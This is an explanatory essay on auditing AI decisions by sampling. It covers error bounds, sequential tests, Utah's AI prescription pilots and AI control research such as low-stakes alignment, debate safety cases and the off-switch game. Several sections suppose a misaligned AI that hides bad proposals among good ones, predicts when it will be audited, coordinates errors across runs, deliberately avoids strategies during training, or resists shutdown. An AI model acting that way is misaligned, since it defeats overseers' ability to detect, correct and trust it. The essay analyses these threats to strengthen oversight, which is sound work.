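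Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 1,000 medium proposals and rejects ten. People then check a random 10% of its decisions and find two bad proposals that it passed and no mistaken rejections. The estimated number of bad proposals is 10 + 2/0.1 = 30. This estimate is right on average even if the AI reviewer is poor, provided the human checks are accurate. A good AI reviewer makes the estimate more precise because its count needs less correction.

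### What a clean record can establish

When spot checks find no bad proposals, the estimated error rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If a share q of proposals is bad and checks always catch them, the probability that n random checks find no bad proposals is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of q that makes this probability 5%, which is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

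If 250 checks find no bad proposals, up to 1.2% of proposals could still be bad. If each check catches only 80% of bad proposals, the bound rises to 1.5%. Without that adjustment, the bound after n checks is 3/n if they find no bad proposals, about 4.7/n if they find one, and about 6.3/n if they find two. In monetary-unit sampling, the bound when auditors find no bad proposals is three times the sampling interval. With an interval of $500,000, bad small and medium proposals would then probably account for less than $1.5 million.

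The rule also gives the number of clean checks, n, that an overseer needs before it can safely stop checking. The upper bound on q, 3/(d·n), must be no higher than the break-even rate, c/(d·L). Since d cancels out, n must be at least 3L/c.

| Proposal | Clean checks needed (3L/c) | Cost of those checks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | $3,000 |
| Medium | 150 | $150,000 |
| Large | 750 | $15 million |

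The checks always cost 3L in total, whatever each one costs, because cheaper checks lower the break-even rate and the overseer then needs more of them. The company can afford this for small proposals, which arrive in thousands. With 20 large proposals a year, 750 clean checks would take more than 37 years, so the company can't expect to gather enough evidence this way to stop checking them. A clean record on $1,000 requests wouldn't justify stopping either, because the agent may make different mistakes on a warehouse refit.

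Rare, very large losses are even harder to rule out. Suppose one proposal in 2,000 would cost $10 million. The expected loss is $5,000 per proposal, but 1,000 perfect checks would still find no such proposal about 61% of the time. The overseer has to limit these losses another way, because the first one it detects may already be too expensive.

The bound also applies only to the system that produced the checked proposals. If a supplier updates its model after 200 of the 250 checks, only the last 50 test the current version, and they are consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. Earlier results might still be relevant if the update was small, but someone has to judge that separately from the calculation.

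### Tests that stay valid while results come in

An overseer rarely fixes the number of checks in advance. It might plan 150 checks to show that fewer than 2% of proposals have a detectable fault, extend the run to about 240 after finding one fault, and extend it again after a second. Each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck, so the overall chance of a wrong pass exceeds 5%. Zhou and colleagues note that someone who watches a conventional p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

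They avoid this with a method that treats a test as a series of bets. The overseer starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that at least 2% of proposals have a detectable fault. Suppose it bets that the true rate is 0.5%. The likelihood ratio then sets the payoffs:

- A clean check multiplies the money by 0.995/0.98, a gain of about 1.5%.
- A fault multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, which leaves a quarter.

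If the true rate is 2%, these bets are fair, and if it is higher, the overseer loses on average. So in either case, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the overseer looks at the results or when it stops. The running total is an e-process.

With no faults, the money reaches $20 after 198 checks, compared with 149 for a test whose length the overseer fixes in advance. For medium proposals, being able to look at the results at any time therefore costs about $49,000 if no faults are found, which seems reasonable for a company that will look at them anyway. Each fault adds about 91 clean checks.

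Zhou and colleagues use these bets to answer a different question, whether the system performs well enough in every group of cases above a minimum size. This question allows targeted checks, so the auditor can look wherever it suspects a weakness and choose each case based on earlier results. If the claim is that every group has a success rate of at least 90%, and the auditor bets on 50%, then three failures in the first five cases multiply its money by about 39, which is enough to reject the claim. Testers of AI systems often use only 10 to 50 cases, and in the paper's experiments as few as 20 were sometimes enough to reach a conclusion.

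An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. The paper proves that passing the audit shows the system is sound in every sizeable group only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak group that exists, and only in the limit of a large budget. Random sampling combined with a good statistical model can meet the first condition, as can methods that actively search for the worst group, but a reviewer who follows the same few hunches every time may not.

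### Utah's prescribing pilots

Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot reduces checking in three stages, and Utah has since approved two similar pilots. One, run by Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in the other, Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review.

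Legion's schedule in the table comes from the Utah Department of Commerce, and Nolla's comes from ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The percentages in brackets are the 95% upper bounds on the rate of detectable faults if reviewers find none, counting one case per patient.

| Pilot | Review before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Ongoing sample | Agreement with physicians needed to advance |
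|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 patients (1.2%) | Next 1,000 patients (0.3%) | 5–10% a month | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests (1.2%) | Next 1,000 requests (0.3%) | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients (3%) | Up to 500 patients (0.6%) | 10% a month | 95% |

Ongoing samples can bound the error rate more tightly for systems that handle more prescriptions. At 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 50 checks, and if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that bound to 0.5% would take a year of checks with no errors. At 20,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample is 1,000 checks, and a single month with no errors would give a bound of 0.3%.

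Doctronic's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy calls for full review in the second phase, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase. A 10% sample of 1,000 renewals would give a bound of 3% on the error rate, ten times the bound from full review.

#### Did physicians agree 91% of the time, or 97%?

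Utah's data for the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot show that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

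Neither figure gives q directly. Asking for a laboratory result doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous, so 9% probably overstates the error rate. But the 97% is biased in the AI's favour because only disagreements went to a second physician, whose opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. To remove this bias, second physicians would also need to review a random sample of the renewals that the first physician approved.

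The choice between the two figures could decide whether a system advances, because 97% would meet Nolla's 95% requirement and 91% would not. Neither would meet Legion's. An agreement threshold therefore means little unless the contract defines who has to agree with whom. The pilots may define agreement differently, so these figures don't show that Doctronic's system is worse than the others.

Chance also affects these percentages a good deal. If each of the first 250 patients asked for one renewal, the AI would recommend about 180 renewals. Agreement in 91% of 180 cases, or 9% disagreement, is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 5% to 14%.

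#### What the thresholds can filter out

Legion's system passes the first stage with at most four disagreements in 250 requests. A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time. The second stage is much stricter, allowing at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests. A system with a 2% rate would almost never pass, and one with a rate of exactly 1% would pass slightly less than half the time.

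Nolla's threshold is looser and its stages are smaller. It could pass with five disagreements in the first 100 patients, when the true rate could still be about 10%. It must also have no serious adverse events, but seeing none in 100 patients only rules out a rate above 3%. This may be acceptable for acne, where a mistake seldom does lasting harm, but the same schedule would be far too short for heart medication.

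The best feature of the three schedules is that two physicians independently review every prescription in Nolla's first stage, which makes it possible to estimate d. Suppose the first physician finds eight faults, the second finds six, and four of these are the same. The first physician caught four of the second's six, so d for the first is about two-thirds, and the total number of faults is about 8 ÷ 2/3 = 12. Together they found ten, so about two escaped both. These estimates are too optimistic if some faults are hard for everyone to find, because both physicians would then tend to miss the same ones.

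Doctronic's reviewers may have such a shared blind spot, because they judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts that a patient's full health record may contain but a pharmacy's dispensing record does not reliably show, such as recent laboratory values or newly diagnosed kidney disease. If the AI never learns of the kidney disease, the physician who reads its summary probably won't either, and more reviews of the same kind would not reveal the omission.

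#### Different drugs and different patients

The 250 patients in Doctronic's first phase are also spread across about 190 drugs. If 4% of them take a blood thinner, that is ten patients, and finding no errors in their ten reviews would only bound the error rate for blood thinners at 26%. The overall bound of 1.2% is therefore weak evidence about the error rate for the drugs where an error could be most harmful.

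In May 2026, the state's AI office proposed handling these drugs separately. Its memorandum would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot. Patients on three anti-clotting drugs would answer screening questions before each refill, see a physician after about 90 days, and then have a physician's review twice a year. Like the sampling formula, the proposal puts more checks where the stakes are higher. It would also keep physicians involved in these cases after the pilot reduces routine review to a sample.

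The memorandum acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among users. People who try an AI service early may be younger or have simpler conditions than later users. If so, the first 250 patients would make the system look safer than it will be in wider use.

#### Who does the checking

Doctronic's own physicians carried out the reviews behind the five-month figures. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for launching with limited evidence and no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review of Doctronic's results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, lets state-approved outside auditors use anonymised patient data for statistical validation. A company that wants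 to advance to the next phase has an interest in a high agreement rate, so outsiders should repeat at least a random sample of its reviews.

Not everyone accepts measuring the error rate as a substitute for reviewing individual cases. In April, Utah's licensing board for doctors asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft state law from November would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. A monthly sample could estimate the error rate very well without any patient's case getting that kind of review.

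### When to check more often again

The state can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot if it misses safety benchmarks, but the agreement doesn't specify an error rate at which sampling would go back to full review. In 1943, Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a rule for factories that specifies when to return to full inspection. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a random fraction. As soon as one of these checks finds a fault, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

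Suppose an overseer requires 150 clean checks in a row and then checks a random tenth. The average share of proposals it checks depends on the rate of detectable faults:

| Rate of detectable faults | Average share checked |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 19% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 4% | 98% |

The overseer can use this rule without knowing q, because the share of proposals checked rises automatically as faults become more common. But the rule can cost more than it saves. For the company's medium proposals, 1.6% of which have detectable faults, it would lead to checks on about 55%. Each check would cost $200 more than it saves on average, so the company would lose about $110,000 a year. The rule suits prescriptions better, because a reviewer may need only minutes and a missed fault could put someone in hospital.

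A betting test can also serve as an alarm that is less prone to false alarms. This time the overseer bets that the fault rate has risen to 2%, against the claim that it is still at most 0.5%. Each fault multiplies the money by four, and each clean check reduces it by about 1.5%. Three faults in the first 79 checks are enough to reach $20 and trigger full review. If the rate has stayed at or below 0.5%, the chance of ever triggering a false alarm is at most 5%.

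This alarm reacts slowly after a long run of clean checks. After 500 of them, the overseer has almost no money left to bet and would need eight faults close together to reach $20. Starting a new bet every month fixes this but allows more false alarms over the year. Zhou and colleagues also develop versions of their tests that allow for a change partway through the sequence.

Some changes should raise the audit rate before any fault appears, most clearly a new model version or a change in how readily the system approves requests. Physicians thought that 31% of the cases Doctronic's AI passed to them did not need their attention, and a co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The extra approvals would be cases that the AI would previously have passed to physicians as doubtful, so the agreement rate on earlier renewals is weak evidence of whether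 they are correct. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs. The health law scholar Michelle Mello warns, in remarks quoted by TechTarget, that suppliers may be able to change a system significantly after its approval with less scrutiny than it first received.

The overseer doesn't have to restart everything after such a change. If Doctronic adds a class of injectable drugs, physicians could review every renewal in that class before it goes out and continue to sample the rest. When the company retunes the AI, it could run the old and new versions on the same requests and send physicians every case where the two disagree and a random sample of those where they agree. The sample is necessary because both versions could make the same mistake.

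## Irreversible harm and AI systems that may be misaligned

An overseer that goes back to full review after a few faults must be able to tolerate those faults. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low Stakes Alignment*, calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can do harm that no later correction repairs.

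Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on an earlier one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to grow no faster than ρ·k·√T. At that rate, a hundred times as many decisions bring ten times the loss, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. But the bound is of little use if ρ·k, the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it, is already more than the overseer can tolerate.

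### The loss before the first catch

The earlier sections mostly assumed that 2% of proposals are bad. A misaligned system might make all of them bad. Suppose it does, and the overseer shuts it down the first time a check exposes a bad proposal. Each proposal has a probability p·d of exposure, so the average number that go ahead before the first catch is

(1 − p·d)/(p·d)

At an audit rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, that is 0.96/0.04, or 24 proposals. To keep the average loss below a tolerance R, the overseer needs

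p·d ≥ L/(L + R)

The table uses a tolerance of $200,000.

| Proposal | Average loss before the first catch at p = 5% | Lowest acceptable p·d | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $24,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Medium | $1.2 million | 20% | 25% |
| Large | $120 million | 96% | No rate is high enough |

Even if the company checks every large proposal, the reviewer misses one bad refit in five, and the company loses an average of $1.25 million before the reviewer first catches one.

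The rate of bad proposals does not appear in these formulas. A misaligned system that hides each bad proposal among fifty good ones does damage more slowly, but the average total before a check first catches a bad proposal is the same.

But an aligned system also makes mistakes, and under a strict rule the company would shut it down for them. If 2% of proposals are bad and p·d is 20%, checks would expose an honest mistake in about one of every 250 medium proposals. The company would presumably investigate before giving up a useful system. If investigators recognise a deliberate fault only half the time, the effective detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the company has to check half of all medium proposals instead of a quarter.

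Losses can also be far above the average. At a 25% audit rate, four bad medium proposals go ahead on average, but there is about a 4% chance that 14 or more do, which would cost at least $700,000. To be 95% sure of losing no more than $200,000, the company would have to check 56% of medium proposals and 1.8% of small ones.

All these figures assume that the check comes before the action and that the overseer reacts at once. Suppose the company spends the money first, gets each review a week later, and handles 40 medium proposals a week. At a 25% audit rate, the fifth bad proposal is on average the first to be caught, and another 40 go ahead before its review arrives. The average loss is then about $2.25 million. Checking every proposal but waiting a week for the results would only reduce it to about $2.1 million, while keeping the 25% rate and getting results after one working day would reduce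 it to $650,000. When checks come after the action, reacting faster can therefore reduce losses more than auditing more proposals.

Small stakes are no protection if reviewers cannot recognise the harm, as with a project split into small requests. Christiano makes the same point about a world where every big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If reviewers audit 5% of proposals and detect 1% of the bad ones they audit, about 2,000 bad proposals go ahead before the first catch. At $1,000 each, these cost $2 million.

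### When no audit rate is high enough

For the large proposal, the company has to change something other than p.

It could improve the check, and a detection rate of 96.2% would be enough. If two reviewers each catch 80% of bad proposals and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%, which leaves an average loss of $208,000, just over the tolerance. A third reviewer reduces the loss to about $40,000 and raises the cost of checking to $60,000 per proposal. More reviewers add little if they all rely on the same false figures from the AI.

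The company could shrink the project. If it checks every proposal and reviewers catch 80% of bad ones, it can accept a stake of up to four times the tolerance, or $800,000. It might refit one part of the warehouse for that sum and look at the results before paying for the rest. A trial like this is good at exposing honest mistakes, but it is weaker against a misaligned system, which could make the trial succeed to get the larger budget.

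The company could make the project reversible. A contract that lets it recover $4.2 million if the refit goes wrong also brings the stake down to $800,000. The contract works whatever the AI's aims are, provided the company notices the problem in time to use it.

The last option is to refuse, which gives up the $500,000 that a good refit would earn. Refusal makes the most sense when the damage could far exceed the budget, because shrinking the project may not reduce that damage. An agent given $800,000 and access to the company's whole customer database could still destroy the database.

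### Learning from a random few decisions

In a low-stakes setting, the overseer can use checks to train the system as well as to catch it misbehaving. Christiano describes one way to do this in *Human in the Counterfactual Loop*. The version on the explanatory website Arbital, *Human in counterfactual loop*, compares this method with three familiar arrangements: a system that runs without supervision, one that does what a person tells it, and one that a person watches and can override.

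Each time the system needs a person's judgement, it randomly selects the case for human review with a small probability, such as 0.001%. If the case is selected, a person receives the relevant context and gives a verdict, possibly long after the decision. Whether or not it is selected, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. The rare real verdicts give the system data to learn from and make the prediction a question with a definite answer.

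Checking this rarely lets a person judge each decision very carefully. One person could oversee thousands of machines by studying a few decisions a day. But a rate this low suits only systems that make a huge number of decisions or share their training data. The company with a hundred requests a week would consult someone about once every 19 years.

Checks at this rate are almost useless for catching a misaligned system, since about 125,000 bad proposals would go ahead before a check caught one. Protection has to come from the system's predictions, which must be accurate and govern what it does. Christiano accepts that every approach to oversight needs the system to cooperate.

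Christiano's follow-up essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* (Arbital), explains what the random choice adds. Developers normally collect training data before they deploy a system, so the system may meet cases unlike those it trained on. If they instead pick the training cases at random from those the system has already acted on, a system that does well on the training cases should also do well on the rest. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, draws the same connection for a proposed type of question-answering AI, which developers would score only in randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answers.

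As with random checks for deterrence, the guarantee holds only if the system cannot predict the lottery. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator. That seems right for a system that isn't trying to guess the result, but if it might be, making a secure draw after the action takes little effort and removes the problem.

The guarantee also covers only average behaviour. Like other spot checks, the sample can easily miss a rare disaster, so the method is suitable only for low-stakes settings.

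### A safety case that tolerates some errors

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one that relies on continued training in a low-stakes setting. Its example is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

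The developers train the agent through debate, in which one AI system looks for flaws in another's answers and a simulated human judge decides which is right. After deployment, they keep training the agent this way, using debate to evaluate every answer and action and retraining the model every k steps. This 100% audit rate is feasible because AI systems do most of the checking. The remaining risk comes from errors that the debate misses.

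The argument makes four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share below a limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They ask how many bad actions, Z, the agent would need to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and its error rate, ε, is 0.1%, so it makes ten errors on average. If sabotage requires 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in one run is less than one in a million.

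A misaligned agent has no reason to make its errors independently. If the limit holds only on average over a hundred runs, the agent could behave perfectly in 99 of them and make 1,000 errors in the other. The limit therefore has to hold within each run, and agents in separate runs must not be able to coordinate. Resetting the data centre is meant to prevent this coordination, although Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating.

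Tolerating errors also weakens Christiano's bound. The total loss gains a second term proportional to ρ·ε·T. Because this term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, the average loss per decision no longer shrinks towards zero.

In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because an agent could do the damage before the next round of training. Buhl and colleagues suggest running debates on candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would help but not fully repair the argument.

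They also say the case is not strong with current techniques, even where stakes are low. One large gap is that nobody knows how to show that a model isn't deliberately avoiding some high-scoring strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them. For now, the sketch is more useful as a list of what an overseer would have to show (an error limit, a reaction time and the number of bad actions needed for harm) than as a reason to check less.

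### When the AI decides whether to ask

Many agents decide for themselves when to stop and ask for permission. An overseer can then check only what the agent submits, so the agent's reasons for asking matter as much as the audit rate.

#### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure what the action is worth to them. Let U be that worth, and π(U) the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. Switching off is worth zero. The robot's incentive to wait is

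Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs.

Suppose a robot estimates that a warehouse refit has a 98% chance of gaining $500,000 and a 2% chance of losing $5 million. Acting at once is worth $390,000 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth $490,000 on average. The $100,000 difference is also what a perfect check would save the overseer under the break-even rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

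If the human can make mistakes, whether the robot should wait depends on the human's error rates and the chance of a bad refit. If the human misses 20% of bad refits and turns down 5% of good ones, waiting is worth $445,500, so the robot still waits. If the human turned down more than about 16% of good refits, the robot would do better by going ahead alone. Even with the original error rates, it would go ahead alone if it estimated the chance of a bad refit at only 0.1%.

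According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), whether a robot waits for a human's decision depends on a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. A robot that is certain of the action's worth will wait only for a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not think a robot should always wait. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

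The theorem's main assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. The human's refusal is then evidence about whether an action serves that goal. A misaligned robot may have no use for this evidence, so the theorem does not show that it would wait for the human's decision. The result is better read as an argument against building overconfident AI than as a protection against misaligned AI.

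#### The Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend this idea to a long series of steps. They cite work by Garber and colleagues (2025) in which even an aligned AI may resist shutdown when it has private information. In their own model, at each step the AI either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. A check happens only if the AI asks and the human oversees. The human cannot override an AI that acts alone, because Overman and Bayati want to isolate what would make it defer voluntarily.

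Their first guarantee is that if the AI gains by acting alone at some step instead of asking, the human does not lose. This assumes that there is a single score that changes by the same amount as a player's own payoff whenever either player changes its behaviour. It also assumes that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the AI and the human the same reward, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee is then true almost by definition, since anything that helps one player helps the other.

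Giving a real AI that reward is hard. If each player's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ at each step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI stops asking at a given step, where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this limit is 40. In one of the paper's experiments, an unsafe action carries a penalty of 50, so even a small difference in rewards could remove most of the protection.

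The second guarantee is that if the two players can avoid every unsafe action, the way of doing so with the lowest oversight cost is stable. This means that neither player can lower that cost and still avoid every unsafe action by changing only its own behaviour.

Overman and Bayati tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as a smart lock or a payment service. A 30-billion-parameter language model played the AI, and a separately trained copy played the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

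This is good evidence that models can learn when to ask, provided the reward indicates which steps are risky. But oversight at a risky step always made the next step safe, so d was in effect 100%, and the AI never gained from hiding anything. Overman and Bayati say their model is meant for cases where people trust an AI too much or cannot keep up with it, and they leave adversarial AI to other methods.

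#### Asking about unfamiliar cases

A designer can also give the agent a rule for when to ask for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in turn and can ask a mentor what to do in each. Every action carries some chance of catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent never observes these chances, and it cannot learn by trial and error because a single error may cause irreparable harm.

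The first result, a negative one, is that in general an agent that asks in a shrinking share of situations as T grows is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could certainly have avoided one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where the mentor's answer in one gives no information about the others. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over a long enough period these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

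The second result shows that an agent can do better under two conditions. The mentor's way of deciding must belong to a known family that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn, and an action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then mostly follows what it has learned, but asks the mentor whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. It also asks at random occasionally to keep learning. As T grows, the share of situations in which it asks and its total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's both approach zero.

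This is a much stronger guarantee than a low average error rate, because it limits the chance of even one catastrophe. But it depends on the mentor's judgment. If the mentor would approve a ruinous refit, the agent learns to approve it too.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to an agent that also has to earn rewards, in a world where some actions cut off parts of the future for good. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the number of questions grows no faster than about

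T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

Here n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The table shows what this means for a million decisions, leaving out constant factors.

| Measurements per situation (n) | Share of decisions on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

Describing a warehouse refit would surely take more than ten measurements, and even with n = 10 the share falls to 10% only after 10²² decisions. Plaut and colleagues point out that starting the agent with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar each situation is.

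The guarantee depends on the agent following the algorithm, which a misaligned agent might not do. An overseer can address this by deciding for itself which proposals are unfamiliar, instead of leaving that to the AI. The finance team could check any proposal unlike those it has already reviewed, such as the first request from a new supplier or the first in a new country, along with a random share of the familiar ones. The AI could still try to make a new kind of project look like an old one.

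### Limiting what an AI can influence

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers an overseer who has no idea whether an AI is aligned. An aligned AI reports the truth. A misaligned AI knows the truth and wants to do as much harm as possible, but cannot contradict facts the overseer already knows.

In their example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating someone who benefits scores 1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and not treating scores 0. Without the AI, the doctor treats nobody and scores 0. The doctor then gives the AI a new piece of information about each patient, which splits the patients into one group of 40% and another of 60%, and asks how this information relates to the need for treatment.

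In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit, the AI reports this, and the average score is 0.4. In the worst case, the AI lies and reports that two-thirds of the larger group benefit and nobody in the smaller group does, which agrees with the known 40% overall. The doctor then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and the average score is −0.6. Someone who weighs these two cases should use the AI only if the best case gets more than 60% of the weight.

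The overseer can limit the damage by restricting what the AI can distinguish. Suppose the treatment works for 25% of patients, and the AI learns only whether a patient belongs to a rare 1%. It can persuade the doctor to treat that 1%, but no lie consistent with the known 25% success rate can make treatment look worthwhile for the other 99%. The average score stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Letting the AI single out 25% of patients widens the range to between −0.25 and 0.25. An overseer can choose the size of the group according to how much loss it can tolerate.

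This protection is weak when the decision is close. If the treatment works for half of all patients, a small lie is enough to change the decision for the 99%. Similarly, a company could let a new agent's advice decide what to do with one warehouse in a hundred, but this limits the damage to that warehouse only if the company has good independent reasons for what it does with the other 99.

The overseer in Fudenberg and Liang's model makes one decision and learns nothing about the AI from its past behaviour. They present the model as a complement to the disguised tests in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*. Testing should eventually let the overseer benefit more from a good AI, but a cap on the AI's influence protects the overseer from the start.

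### Expected loss or the worst case

For the large proposal, the break-even rule and the tolerance rule give different results. Under the break-even rule, the refit should be checked and approved if it passes, but under the tolerance rule no audit rate is high enough. The results differ because the break-even rule assumes that 2% of proposals are bad, while the tolerance rule assumes that all of them could be.

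An overseer can connect the two with a single probability, m, the chance that the system is misaligned and makes only bad proposals. If the system is aligned, checking a refit and approving it if it passes is worth $450,000 on average, after subtracting the cost of the check and the losses from bad refits that pass. If the system is misaligned, the same policy loses $1.02 million on average. An overseer who minimises expected loss should follow the policy if m is below about 31%. If a misaligned system could use the refit to do $500 million of damage, the limit falls to about 0.45%.

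Nobody can measure m precisely enough for the expected-loss rule. A clean record on small proposals is weak evidence, since a misaligned system may behave well until it handles a large one. The company also cannot treat each proposal as a separate test, because they all come from the same system. By the rule of three, showing that m is below 0.45% would take about 670 independent systems of the same type, all confirmed to be aligned. The decision in the $500 million case therefore depends on a value of m that is mostly guesswork.

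A defender of the rule can reply that anyone who turns down the refit is also acting on a judgement about m, namely that it is above the limit, and that leaving the number unstated does not make the judgement better founded. An overseer who is unsure can use the highest value of m that seems reasonable. For the ordinary $5 million refit, even a pessimist who put m at 10% should go ahead after a check. The exact value matters only when the possible damage is very large.

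The worst-case rule has the opposite weakness, because it gives up benefits to avoid harms that may be extremely unlikely. A company that refused all 20 large proposals in a year would lose about $9 million if the system was aligned. The rule also depends on what the overseer counts as possible. If every imaginable disaster counted, the company could not approve even a $1,000 advertising test.

Supporters of the worst-case rule can answer that the company need only apply it to harm it could not undo or survive, because it would have no chance to offset such a loss with later gains. Even then, the company often doesn't have to refuse outright, because a smaller or more reversible project can keep much of the benefit.

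An overseer can also combine the two rules. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case for the harm each error does, but estimate how often errors occur. Fudenberg and Liang let the overseer put any weight it likes on the worst case. The company could similarly decide by expected loss as long as the total damage a misaligned system could do stays within the company's tolerance. Above that limit, it could require a better check, a smaller project or a way to undo the action. A tolerance of $200,000 would rule out the $5 million refit in its present form, although the expected-loss rule would approve it at any m below 31%. A company that could survive losing $5 million should probably set a higher tolerance for a project like this, and save the strict limit for damage it could not recover from.

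## Checking part of a justification, or only the disputed ones

So far every check has covered the whole justification, but an overseer can also examine only part of it.

Suppose the case for the warehouse refit is a chain of 100 steps, one of which is false. A reviewer who checks five steps at random will find the false one 5% of the time. To find it 80% of the time, the reviewer has to check 80 steps. Checking half the steps takes half the work and finds half as many faults, so the best choice is still to check all of them or none, as under the break-even rule.

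Partial checks work better if the proposer must argue in a form where any falsehood shows up in many places, or if an opponent earns a reward for pointing to the false step.

### Arguments that spread a falsehood

If 20 of the 100 steps were false, five random checks would find at least one of them 68% of the time. For mathematical claims, computer scientists can turn one error into many. Suppose a proposer claims that two lists of 100 whole numbers are identical, but they differ in one place. Comparing the entries at one random position finds the difference 1% of the time. The proposer can instead use each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and write out its value at 10,007 points, in arithmetic that wraps around at the prime number 10,007. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than 99 points, so comparing their values at one random point finds the difference at least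 99% of the time.

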